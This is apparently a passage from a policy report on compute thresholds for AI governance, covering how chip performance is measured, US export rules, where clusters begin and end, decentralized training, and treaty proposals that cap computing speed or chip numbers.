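In 8-bit the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the result is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, which differs by only eight because of rounding. TPP is roughly a count of the bits a chip can process per second. Switching between formats doesn't change it as long as halving the bits exactly doubles the speed.

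The rule of thumb holds for the H100 and the B200 but breaks down for the B300 and Rubin.

| Chip | 16-bit speed × 16 | 8-bit speed × 8 | 4-bit speed × 4 | H100-equivalents by TPP | H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | none | 1 | 1 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 8.8 | 4.0 |

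The circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so a designer who favors short numbers can more than double a chip's speed when the bits halve. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit. When the product of speed and bit length differs between formats, the export rules take the highest, which gives each chip a single TPP. This measure is still much better than counting operations. For Rubin, switching from 16-bit to 4-bit changes the number of operations by a factor of almost nine but the product by a factor of 2.2, and using the highest product removes that remaining difference.

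A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its TPP divided by 15,824. Different chips can be added together in this unit, so 10,000 H100s and 10,000 B200s make about 33,000 H100-equivalents. The unit can also be based on 16-bit speed alone. The two definitions agreed until Blackwell Ultra, but for Rubin, the newest chip, they differ by more than a factor of two. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, which would let an owner keep one Rubin if the unit is based on TPP, or three if it is based on 16-bit speed.

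Restating the 10^20 line in TPP requires choosing a number format. If the drafters meant 16-bit operations, the line is 10^8 trillion operations times 16, or 1.6 billion TPP. If they meant 8-bit, it is 800 million. Reaching 1.6 billion TPP takes 101,000 H100s, 44,400 B200s or 11,400 Rubins. A lawmaker would make the choice of format once, in the text of the rule, instead of leaving it to each owner.

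### Export limits for countries and companies

Until 2025 the bureau used TPP mainly to decide which chips needed an export licence. It had simplified the categories in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The stricter category covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, less than a third of an H100's. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance is high enough for their area, which includes small chips that a buyer could combine.

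The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, extended the use of TPP from single chips to whole countries. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with terms that depended on the buyer's location. Companies from 18 close allies could generally buy freely after certifying that they would follow certain conditions. China and other arms-embargoed countries remained barred. For buyers from all other countries, including India, Switzerland and Malaysia, the bureau set limits in TPP, with the highest limits for "validated" companies, which had passed a security review.

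| Limit in the diffusion rule | TPP | H100s | Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer's purchases per year without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 190 |
| A whole country's licensed chips, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 5,600 |
| One validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 4,500 |
| The same, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 | 11,300 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 36,200 |

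The figures in the H100 column are nearly round, so the officials presumably chose numbers of H100s and then multiplied. A country's whole allocation was about half the 10^20 threshold when counted in 16-bit operations and almost equal to it in 8-bit operations.

A country could receive more than the limit of 790 million TPP in two ways. The bureau could double the limit for governments that gave security assurances. Validated companies also had separate allocations, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains, so a country that attracted several of them could receive many times the original limit.

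Officials could add up TPP without deciding which chips formed a cluster. This simplifies rationing but makes the total a poor measure of training capacity. Fifty unconnected sites with 1,000 H100s each would use as much of a country's allocation as one site with 50,000.

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that the limits would tighten as chips improved. It calculates that a country's allocation would shrink from about 50,000 H100s to 22,000 B200s and then to 13,200 GB300s (Blackwell Ultra chips). But those 13,200 chips have the same total TPP as the 50,000 H100s, so the allocation is unchanged by the rule's own measure. The country falls behind only relative to the leading companies, which keep building larger clusters, and the bureau intended that. The objection has more force for buyers who need 16-bit speed. Rubin's TPP comes from its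 short formats, so a country that used its whole allocation on Rubins would get less than half the 16-bit speed it would get from H100s.

The company limits rose on a fixed schedule, growing eightfold between early 2025 and early 2027. The bureau estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would need and set the limits about 12 months behind that estimate. Epoch AI has found that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, a pace that gives elevenfold growth in two years. The schedule was therefore a little slow, but it followed actual growth far more closely than a fixed number would have. The bureau declined to set limits beyond 2027.

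Another part of the rule used percentages, so it needed no schedule. Validated companies from the United States and its close allies could place no more than 25 percent of their total TPP outside the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their TPP in the United States. These percentages keep the same meaning as chips get faster, because faster chips raise both the part and the total. They limit where a company puts its computing capacity, but not how much it has.

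The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, and people often describe the rule as withdrawn. According to *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the administration had still not formally rescinded the rule by late February 2026, and a later government could start enforcing it again. In August 2026 a copy of the regulations on the trade-information site CustomsMobile still included the instruction for applicants to add up TPP separately for each country with an allocation.

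The bureau's May 2025 guidance to exporters used electric power as its measure instead. It advised chip sellers to look more closely at data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, according to Morgan Lewis. A seller can ask about and check a site's power supply more easily than it can find out how much TPP a foreign customer already owns.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing applications to export chips with a TPP below 21,000 to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, provided that exporters meet certain conditions. NVIDIA's H200 falls below this limit, but Blackwell and Rubin don't. The limit applies to each chip and doesn't by itself restrict a cluster's total capacity. About 101,000 H200s would together reach 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit. The bureau also limited the speed of each chip's memory.

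### What peak speed leaves out

Peak speed, whether measured in operations per second or in TPP, does not account for utilization, the share of that speed a job achieves. An estimate of training time or cost therefore needs both a number format and a utilization. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization when they estimate the cost of training runs on rented B200s.

Utilization would still be a bad basis for a legal threshold. It varies from job to job and only the owner can measure it, whereas peak speed stays the same whoever owns the chip.

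Memory is a more serious omission. Arithmetic usually limits the training of a large model, but memory often limits the running of one. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User Guide* covers both limits, and its notation helps explain the difference. Multiplying an M × K table of model weights by a K × N table of inputs, with one column for each piece of text being processed, takes M × N × K multiply-and-add steps, but the chip has to fetch only M × K weights. It therefore uses each weight N times per fetch. In training, N is in the thousands, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. When a chatbot answers a single user, it produces one word fragment, or token, at a time, so N is 1 and the chip uses each weight only once per fetch.

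An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read 3.35 terabytes per second from it. A model with 70 billion weights, stored in 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes and just fits. To produce one token the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes, which takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 140 billion operations, or 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's 8-bit speed. For more than 99 percent of the time, the circuits that determine the H100's TPP have nothing to do. Serving many users together helps, because they share each reading of the weights, but it takes almost 300 simultaneous users before arithmetic becomes the limit. (Even this is optimistic, since the chip also has to store and read a record of each user's conversation.)

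Two chips with the same TPP can therefore differ considerably in how well they run models. The clearest example is the H200, which Lockwood's technical notes on supercomputing hardware describe as an H100 with more and faster memory. The H200 can serve more users and hold larger models, but both chips count the same under a threshold set in operations per second or TPP.

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit speed rose by a factor of 8.8, memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip reads its memory) by 6.6 and memory capacity by 3.6. So a Rubin counts as 8.8 H100-equivalents but can hold a model only 3.6 times as large. The bandwidth increase is based on the 22 terabytes per second in the June 2026 data sheet. NVIDIA's page for the Rubin rack lists 19.2, which would make the increase a factor of 5.7.

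Manufacturers' claims about how well their hardware runs models are even harder to convert into a threshold. NVIDIA projects that an eight-chip Rubin server will produce ten times as many tokens as its B200 server, though the Rubin server's TPP is only 3.9 times as high. Part of the difference comes from memory and faster links, but NVIDIA also used sparse 4-bit arithmetic for Rubin and dense for the B200.

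Export officials have started to consider memory bandwidth as well as TPP. The January 2026 rule requires a chip's total memory bandwidth to be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that this is measured between the processor and its memory chips. A new US tariff on some advanced chips also uses both measures, with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a range for memory bandwidth, according to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*. Under the diffusion rule, exporters who used a notification procedure for certain less powerful chips had to report both the chips' memory bandwidth and the total TPP of the finished cluster.

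A facility threshold could do the same, with one limit on total TPP and another on total memory bandwidth. TPP alone is probably enough for a rule meant to catch the training of the largest models. But if the government is concerned about how many copies of a capable model a site could run at once, a rule that ignores memory bandwidth would miss much of what determines that number.

### When clusters passed the line

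In 2023, the threshold was far above the capacity of the cluster that trained GPT-4, the best-known AI model. According to CSIS, OpenAI used roughly 25,000 A100s, the generation of chip before the H100. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the cluster's peak was 7.8 × 10^18 operations per second, about a thirteenth of the threshold.

The diffusion rule limited a validated company to 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Because the bureau set its limits about a year behind the leaders, it evidently expected the most advanced models to need a cluster of that size by the end of 2024. Such a cluster performs almost exactly 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit. By the same reasoning, the bureau expected the most advanced models to need about 2.7 × 10^20 by the end of 2025. These were planning assumptions, and the bureau didn't publish a list of clusters to go with them.

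By 2026 a cluster no longer had to be among the world's largest to pass the threshold. A 100-megawatt site, which uses about a tenth of the power of the biggest sites, holds 40,000 Rubin chips under NVIDIA's specifications. It performs 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit, 7 × 10^20 in 8-bit and 1.4 × 10^21 in 4-bit. The Amazon campus at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power in November 2026, would reach about 7 × 10^20 in 16-bit even if all its chips were H100s, assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the other equipment.

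Governments are planning clusters of this size too. NVIDIA is working with the Japanese company Noetra on a national AI site with 27,500 Rubins. Its capacity would be only 10 percent above the threshold of 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit, but almost ten times the threshold in 4-bit. Many smaller clusters will be above the threshold in 4-bit and below it in 16-bit, as is any cluster with between about 2,900 and 25,000 Rubins. A count of clusters over the threshold therefore means little unless it specifies the number format.

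## Where one computing cluster ends and another begins

Even after a rule specifies the number format, an owner has to know which chips to count together. Noetra's 27,500 Rubin chips would exceed 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit format. If Noetra moved half of them to another city, each half would fall well short of that figure, and a threshold set there would cover them only if the law treated the two sites as one cluster.

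### Two legal definitions

The White House order of 2023 covered only machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and joined by a network of over 100 gigabits per second. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the single-datacenter condition and raised the speed to 300. It gave no reason in the Federal Register for either change. The higher speed would have left out some older or cheaper clusters, because network equipment commonly runs at 100, 200 or 400 gigabits per second, and large AI clusters typically use 400 or more.

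Both texts also require the machines to be "transitively connected". If machine A has a fast cable to machine B, and B has one to machine C, then data can travel from A to C through B on fast links. All three therefore belong to one cluster, even though no cable runs directly from A to C. If the cable from B to C carried only 50 gigabits per second, C would not belong to the cluster. Machines in a large data center connect through switches, and hardly any two of them share a cable, so without the word "transitively" an owner could argue that a hall of 50,000 chips was thousands of tiny clusters.

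Neither text specifies whether the minimum speed applies to a single cable or to the combined speed of all the cables between two groups of machines. Ten cables of 100 gigabits per second carry 1,000 together, but none is faster than 100.

### Two buildings and two campuses

An owner with two groups of 15,000 Rubin chips has to report them only if they form one cluster. In 16-bit, each group performs 6 × 10^19 operations per second, which is below the reporting threshold, while the two together perform 1.2 × 10^20, which is above it.

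| Where the two groups are | 2023 order | 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| One building, networked at 200 Gbit/s | Report | No report |
| Two buildings on one campus, linked at 400 Gbit/s | Report only if the campus is a "single datacenter" | Report |
| Two campuses 500 km apart, linked at 400 Gbit/s | No report | Report only if the link is "data center networking" |
| Two campuses 500 km apart, linked at 200 Gbit/s | No report | No report |

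The order doesn't define a data center, so an owner who preferred not to report could call each of the two buildings on one campus a data center. Epoch AI would count them as a single site.

The 2024 proposal settles the case of the single campus but leaves some doubt about the two distant ones. The regulation itself refers to "data center networking", while the bureau's introduction mentions only "networking". A fast fiber line between two cities qualifies if the longer phrase describes a type of equipment, but not if it means the network inside a data center. The first reading seems likelier because the bureau had just removed the single-site requirement, but a final rule should have made this explicit.

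If two companies each owned one of the linked campuses, neither would possess the whole cluster, and the proposal didn't specify which of them had to report it.

### How much data passes between sites

Chips that train a model together must keep its weights in sync. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes how the chips analyze a batch of data, make a small improvement to the weights and pass it on to all the other chips. A large training run repeats this cycle an enormous number of times.

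The simplest way to spread the work over several sites is data parallelism. Each site has its own copy of the model and processes a share of each batch. The sites then exchange gradients, which are lists of proposed changes, one for each weight. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculated the traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, a full set of gradients takes about 810 gigabytes. A batch took 6.2 seconds, so each copy of the model had to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second, or a little over 1,000 gigabits per second in each direction. This is more than three times the minimum speed in the 2024 proposal.

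Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for training a large model across separate sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights over connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second would take 5,000 years.

One remedy is to exchange gradients less often. With DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers published in 2023, each site trains alone for up to 500 batches before the sites combine their results, and the model comes out only slightly worse. Developers can also compress the gradients by rounding each number to fewer bits or by sending only the largest changes. Scher and Thiergart assume that each technique reduces the traffic by a factor of 100. Together they bring the Llama figure down to about 105 megabits per second, which many households can get. (The factor is a rough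 guess, as they admit, because researchers had tested the two techniques separately and mostly on much smaller models.)

The speed condition in the legal texts therefore doesn't mark the point at which sites can work together. A link of 300 gigabits per second is too slow for training a model like Llama in the ordinary way, but nearly 3,000 times faster than the newer methods would need. As the last row of the table shows, two campuses linked at 200 gigabits per second could train one model together, but neither text would treat them as one cluster.

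Training across several sites wastes some computing, and the waste grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. A naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single cluster for the same result. A company with a few large campuses therefore loses much less than a network of thousands of small contributors.

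### Training runs across several sites

Some of the largest developers already train models across multiple sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained in more than one data center, though neither company has published how far apart the data centers were. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* In May 2025, NVIDIA tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft plans to link its large AI sites, including the Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, into a network for training across regions.

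The main reason to split a training run across sites is electricity, since a utility can more easily supply a few hundred megawatts in each of several places than several gigawatts in one. Epoch AI modeled a hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster of 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with spare capacity and all joined by a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber. The sites would exchange gradients after every batch, so each link would have to carry 6 million gigabits per second. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, and training would take at most 5 percent longer than on one site. Epoch AI still expects companies to build single campuses where they can find the power, because splitting a run adds engineering work, permits and points of failure.

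The smallest of those 23 sites would draw 300 megawatts and run at almost three times the 2023 threshold at 16-bit precision. Its owner would have to report it whether or not the law counted the sites together. Where one cluster ends therefore matters little for a reporting rule aimed at the very largest companies, but it matters a lot for a cap, because an owner could keep every site below the limit and still exceed it many times over in total.

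Training runs over ordinary internet links are much smaller. The largest published one produced *Covenant-72B* (2026), a model with 72 billion weights. Anyone could contribute machines without approval, and the model performs about as well as comparable ones trained in data centers. According to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), its training took 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is about a two-hundredth of the order's reporting threshold for models, and roughly half the total at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training.

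A smaller run is harder for facility rules to cover, because it hardly used data centers. In *Agora* (2026), which is unrelated to Georgetown's database of the same name, the company Pluralis Research describes training a model with 8.6 billion weights on 330 contributed machines in 40 days. Most of the machines had consumer graphics cards and home-grade connections, and they joined and left freely. The run was 63 percent as efficient as training on H100s in one place. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token of training text, it took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations. That is above the 10^22 at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring, but no facility threshold would have applied to any of the machines.

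Sources disagree about how soon such networks could matter at the frontier. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing of the leading models, but were growing 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the leaders. If both trends held, the gap would close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will hold that long, because it thinks enough hardware will be hard to collect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, however, warns that governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training within a decade. Epoch AI's argument is convincing for open networks of volunteers, which have to recruit their hardware in public, but less so for a government that already owns the chips.

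### Limiting the links

That government is the one Scher and Thiergart have in mind. They imagine a treaty that prohibits large training runs and a state that wants to break it. A run that needs 100,000 H100s, almost exactly the number at the 10^20 line, could take place in 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. Each site would have a twentieth of the reportable speed and draw about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes. Even if splitting the run made it 30 percent more expensive, they argue, a determined state would pay. (They also expect that without such a treaty most large runs would stay in a few big data centers, since nobody would have a reason to hide them.)

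One proposal would limit the connections between chips. Inspectors would divide a data center into pods of, say, 128 chips. Chips inside a pod would communicate at full speed, but each pod could exchange data with everything outside it at only about 1 megabit per second.

A limit on bandwidth between pods would still let a pod run a model for users, because it would send and receive only text, which takes far less bandwidth than training. For Llama 3.1 405B, Scher and Thiergart estimate that the text takes no more than 85 kilobytes per second, while ordinary training takes 131 gigabytes per second, about 1.5 million times as much. Even after they allow for a 10,000-fold saving from newer training methods, training needs about 150 times as much bandwidth as the text. A limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second is just above what the text requires and would make training about 100 times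 slower.

Inspectors could check the limit by looking at the network equipment and installing cameras, without seeing anyone's code, data or model weights. The limit would also work on chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility as high and think it would take less than two years to develop.

They acknowledge several drawbacks. At 1 megabit per second, loading the Llama model onto a pod would take 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that occasionally opened a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods might be unable to produce images or video. Inspectors would have to rule out hidden second connections, which might require shielding each pod against radio signals. A country that left the treaty could quickly restore the fast links. The numbers would need regular revision because they rest on one model and on guesses about future training methods. The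 margin is also much narrower when sites divide a model's layers among themselves instead of each holding a full copy.

Their most serious doubt is that the limit wouldn't stop developers from using models to generate training data, because a pod that does this is only running a model. This doubt has grown since 2024 because much of the computing in recent training now goes into generating such data. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, and the chips spend most of their time producing the attempts. Epoch AI reports that when Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way over the internet, the machines that produced the attempts used four times as much computing as those that updated the weights. Limits on links between pods would slow the updates but barely affect the production of attempts.

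The limit also works only on chips that inspectors already know about. They could use it to show that a declared data center isn't taking part in a larger run, but not to find the other 19.

### Counting by owner, lowering the line or counting chips

Lawmakers could also apply the threshold to the total computing capacity an owner has. A company that owned all 20 sites would then have to report 100,000 chips, however far apart the sites were and however slow the links between them. The diffusion rule's limits for validated companies already worked roughly like this. Counting by owner avoids most disputes about buildings and cables, but it needs rules for subsidiaries and joint ventures. It would also cover a cloud company with many small sites that never work together.

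Kryś and colleagues call training "distributed" when one organization coordinates many sites, and "decentralised" when many contributors pool their machines with nobody in charge. Counting by owner covers distributed training as long as the organization owns the hardware, but it misses decentralised runs like *Covenant-72B*. It also misses a customer who rents from several cloud companies at once, because each company sees only part of the job. Kryś and colleagues think cloud companies would have to share information with one another to catch such customers.

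Counting by owner would improve a threshold in megawatts just as much. Together, the 20 sites would total 120 megawatts and exceed a 100-megawatt threshold, though each alone is far below it. The total would have to exclude buildings without AI chips, however, or ordinary web hosting would put many companies over the threshold.

Lowering the threshold is simpler because it needs no new definitions. A threshold of 4 × 10^18 operations per second would cover every site with 5,000 H100s. But 14 racks of Rubins would also cross it, so the government would receive reports from many ordinary businesses, and an owner could still stay below it by dividing the chips into smaller groups. Rahman concludes that low cluster thresholds alone leave a gap, and he recommends adding chip registries, whistleblower rewards and short-notice inspections. He doubts that governments could usefully restrict internet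 speeds instead, because there are too many broadband customers to check.

Lowering a power threshold works badly. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, and a 5-megawatt threshold would cover many more. Most of them would have no AI chips, and some run governments' classified networks, which any state would be reluctant to open to inspectors.

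Scher and Thiergart prefer to count chips wherever they are, starting at the factory. Fewer than 20 plants make the advanced chips, so a registry could record each one when it is made and each time it is sold. The boundary between clusters would then matter much less, because splitting training across sites doesn't reduce the number of chips needed. It usually increases that number, since some of the computing is wasted.

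A chip registry would initially omit chips already sold, and it would probably leave out consumer graphics cards like those used to train the Pluralis model. It also wouldn't show which chips work together, so officials would still need a rule for deciding whom to inspect. The obvious one is to go by the number of chips each owner controls.

Counting chips doesn't directly show whether a site exceeds a threshold in megawatts, but inspectors can compare the number of registered chips with the site's metered power use. If the registry lists 5,000 H100s at an address, the site should draw about 6 megawatts for them, and a draw of 30 megawatts would need an explanation.

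For a national reporting law, counting by owner is probably enough, because most companies will report honestly once they know what to add up. Scher and Thiergart themselves think that monitoring data centers may be enough for domestic regulation. Counting by owner would not be enough between rival governments, because a state could divide its chips among any number of nominal owners, so the chip registry is the better option there.

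## Treaty proposals that limit computing speed or chip numbers

Three proposals for an international agreement on AI set thresholds for computing facilities, which differ by a factor of more than 6,000 from the lowest to the highest. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and others at the campaign group ControlAI, would require a license from 10^17 operations per second and cap facilities at 10^19. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* has a threshold at 10^18 and a cap at 10^20. The 2023 US order only required a report above 10^20.

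All three aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at practically everything. Miotti's plan is meant to delay it for 20 years. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and listed facility speeds for only these three. A fourth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, limits only the total computing used to train a model. The others focus on verification and don't specify numerical limits.

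### Speeds and the training totals they go with

Each of the three proposals also limits training compute. The table shows how long a cluster exactly at each speed threshold would take to reach the matching training compute limit, assuming 16-bit precision and no idle time.

| Threshold | Operations per second | H100s | Training total | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-chip rule, monitored training | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | 10^22 | 7.3 days |
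| 16-chip rule, prohibited training | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| Miotti's licence | 10^17 | 101 | 10^25 | 3.2 years |
| Miotti's cap | 10^19 | 10,100 | 10^27 | 3.2 years |
| Aguirre's lower threshold | 10^18 | 1,010 | 10^25 | 116 days |
| Aguirre's cap | 10^20 | 101,000 | 10^27 | 116 days |

Miotti's speed limits help enforce the training limits. Training a model that requires a licence would take over three years on an unlicensed cluster, and training a prohibited model would take just as long on the largest legal cluster. Under Aguirre's speed limits, a cluster could reach his training limits in only 116 days, which is a practical length for a training run. His speed limits therefore do little to stop anyone from exceeding his training limits, and he mainly intends them to limit how fast finished models run.

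The caps are low by current standards. The cluster that trained GPT-4 would have fallen just under Miotti's cap. Noetra's planned 27,500 Rubin chips would exceed that cap elevenfold at 16-bit precision.

### What happens above each threshold

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for governments on the licensing scheme, would require cloud companies and data centers that operate above 10^17 operations per second to hold a "compute licence". Licensees would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. Developers would need a separate licence to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, and another to build applications on a licensed model. National regulators would issue all three licences. ControlAI proposes creating these regulators by giving legal powers to the AI safety institutes that several governments already have.

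The brief presents the compute licence as a way to keep large-scale computing from being used for unregulated AI development, but it doesn't explain why the threshold is 10^17 operations per second or specify a number format. At this threshold, whether some fairly small owners need a licence depends on the format. A company with a single eight-chip Rubin server would need one if capacity were measured in 4-bit operations (nearly 3 × 10^17 per second), but not if it were measured in 16-bit operations (about 3 × 10^16).

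ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues that a national ban on new data centers would not by itself stop superintelligence, because it doesn't directly target superintelligence development. It recommends prohibiting that development worldwide through conditional agreements, so that no country holds back alone.

Aguirre would have companies report the computing used to train and run any model above 10^25 operations or 10^18 operations per second. They could start with quarterly good-faith estimates but would later have to attach cryptographic proof to each output. Under the facility rule in Aguirre's *Appendixes* (2025), chips in a fast-networked cluster capable of 10^18 operations per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The governor would receive usage data and requests for more computing, and could switch the cluster off by not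 answering. By default the governor would be the company that sold the chips, which would give a seller like NVIDIA a lot of power. Aguirre mentions that the system could instead require signatures from several governors.

Scher and colleagues propose confining clusters above 16 H100-equivalents to declared facilities with inspectors. At these facilities, training runs below 10^22 operations would need no approval. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must both be on site and may refuse. The proposal would prohibit runs above 10^24, except for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

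The draft doesn't cap the size of a declared facility. A company could keep 100,000 H100s in one building to run existing models, which Miotti's cap would not allow. Although the draft has by far the lowest threshold, it is therefore more permissive for a large cloud company that only runs models for users, and much stricter for a university department with three servers.

### What Aguirre's cap applies to

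Aguirre's limit of 10^20 in *Keep the Future Human* applies to "the compute rate of AI model outputs". The *Appendixes* define this rate as the computing used to produce a system's next output, divided by the time since the last one. The rate is about the same as a cluster's speed when the cluster runs a single model steadily, but the two can differ greatly in other cases. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limit as a prohibited processing speed, next to Miotti's 10^19, so readers could easily mistake it for a maximum cluster size.

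A cluster training a model produces no outputs for users, so only the training limit of 10^27 operations would seem to apply, however fast the machines are. A data center that answers millions of unrelated questions seems to stay below the speed cap, because each answer uses only a small part of its capacity. If the same machines ran thousands of AI agents on one project, their computing would count together, since Aguirre includes every computation that could have changed the result.

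The US order's threshold included idle chips, so an inspector could check it by counting chips. Aguirre's cap would let an owner keep 101,000 H100s, or ten times as many, as long as no AI system ran at 10^20 operations per second. Checking that cap requires knowing which computations contributed to which outputs, so the proposal needs chips that report their own activity.

Aguirre argues that a hard limit on training, combined with a limit on running speed, can probably prevent AI from improving itself out of control, though some dangerous systems might still fall below both limits. He set the training limit at 10^27 because that was more computation than any training run had used at the time. He doesn't derive the speed limit of 10^20, and he calls both numbers starting points.

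The rules for counting operations aren't settled either, and Aguirre leaves them to a standards body. They matter because the number of chips needed to reach a given speed depends on numerical precision. He equates 10^18 operations per second with roughly 1,000 H100s or 100 B200s, but the H100 figure is right for 16-bit numbers and the B200 figure is right only for 4-bit. At 16-bit precision, reaching that speed takes about 440 B200s.

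He acknowledges that faster hardware would bring ever smaller clusters, and eventually single chips, under the rules. He also cites a study in which the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year, and concedes that if the most capable AI follows that trend, a limit on computing won't be useful for very long.

### How the 16-chip rule defines a cluster

Scher and colleagues call anything above their threshold a "covered chip cluster". Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their server cases total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on a job together. Any one of these conditions is enough, whereas the 2023 American definition required both a shared site and a fast network. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are therefore a covered cluster even if no cable connects them.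 Two such servers are not covered, because their 16 chips do not exceed the threshold.

The 25-gigabit figure is meant to be faster than any connection outside a data center, so that ordinary internet users don't form a cluster by accident. Because it applies to the sum of the links, nobody can get around it by using many slow cables. And if a hundred small sites train one model over home internet, the third condition makes them a single cluster regardless of speed. (An inspector would still have to discover that they were working together.)

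The rule covers any cluster that exceeds either a speed threshold or a memory threshold. The speed threshold is 253,184 TPP, the combined TPP of 16 H100s. The memory threshold is 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to the chips, which is 16 times the H100's 80 gigabytes. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had no memory threshold.

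The memory threshold is meant to make it harder to spread an illegal training run over many small sites. With data parallelism, each site needs enough memory for the whole model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so 1,280 gigabytes is enough for a model with roughly 80 billion weights, only slightly larger than the volunteers' *Covenant-72B*. Developers can get around this by dividing a model's layers among sites, but then the sites have to exchange data more often.

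The memory limit mostly affects older chips. The larger version of the A100 has as much memory as an H100 but less than a third of its 16-bit speed. Seventeen of these A100s exceed the 1,280-gigabyte limit, although together they are only about as fast as five H100s. Rubins reach the speed limit first. Two of them together have a TPP of 280,000, which is over the limit, but only 576 gigabytes of memory. An eight-chip Rubin server is more than four times over the speed limit.

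### Moving chips into declared sites

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find all its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would list the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist, and the country would have to update it at least every 90 days. A country would also have to give 14 days' notice and get approval from the agreement's technical body before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, so that a country could not report hidden chips as broken.

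Large data centers could keep their current locations and owners. The owner of a small cluster might have to ship it to a bigger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors should be able to reach any site within, for example, 12 hours of landing at an international airport. A country may not spread its chips across too many sites to monitor, and the technical body can order it to consolidate them further.

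Owners may keep groups of chips below the threshold outside declared facilities if they don't combine them, rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales for signs that someone is assembling a new cluster. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip but decided against it, partly because they expect few chips to be left over once all the clusters are registered.

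The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large data centers in days or weeks, but they admit moving chips could take longer because the receiving sites may need new buildings. They also describe a staged version, in which clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents are declared and centralized in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. Inspectors could then start with the easiest sites to find, but a government that wanted to cheat would have more time to hide its smaller ones.

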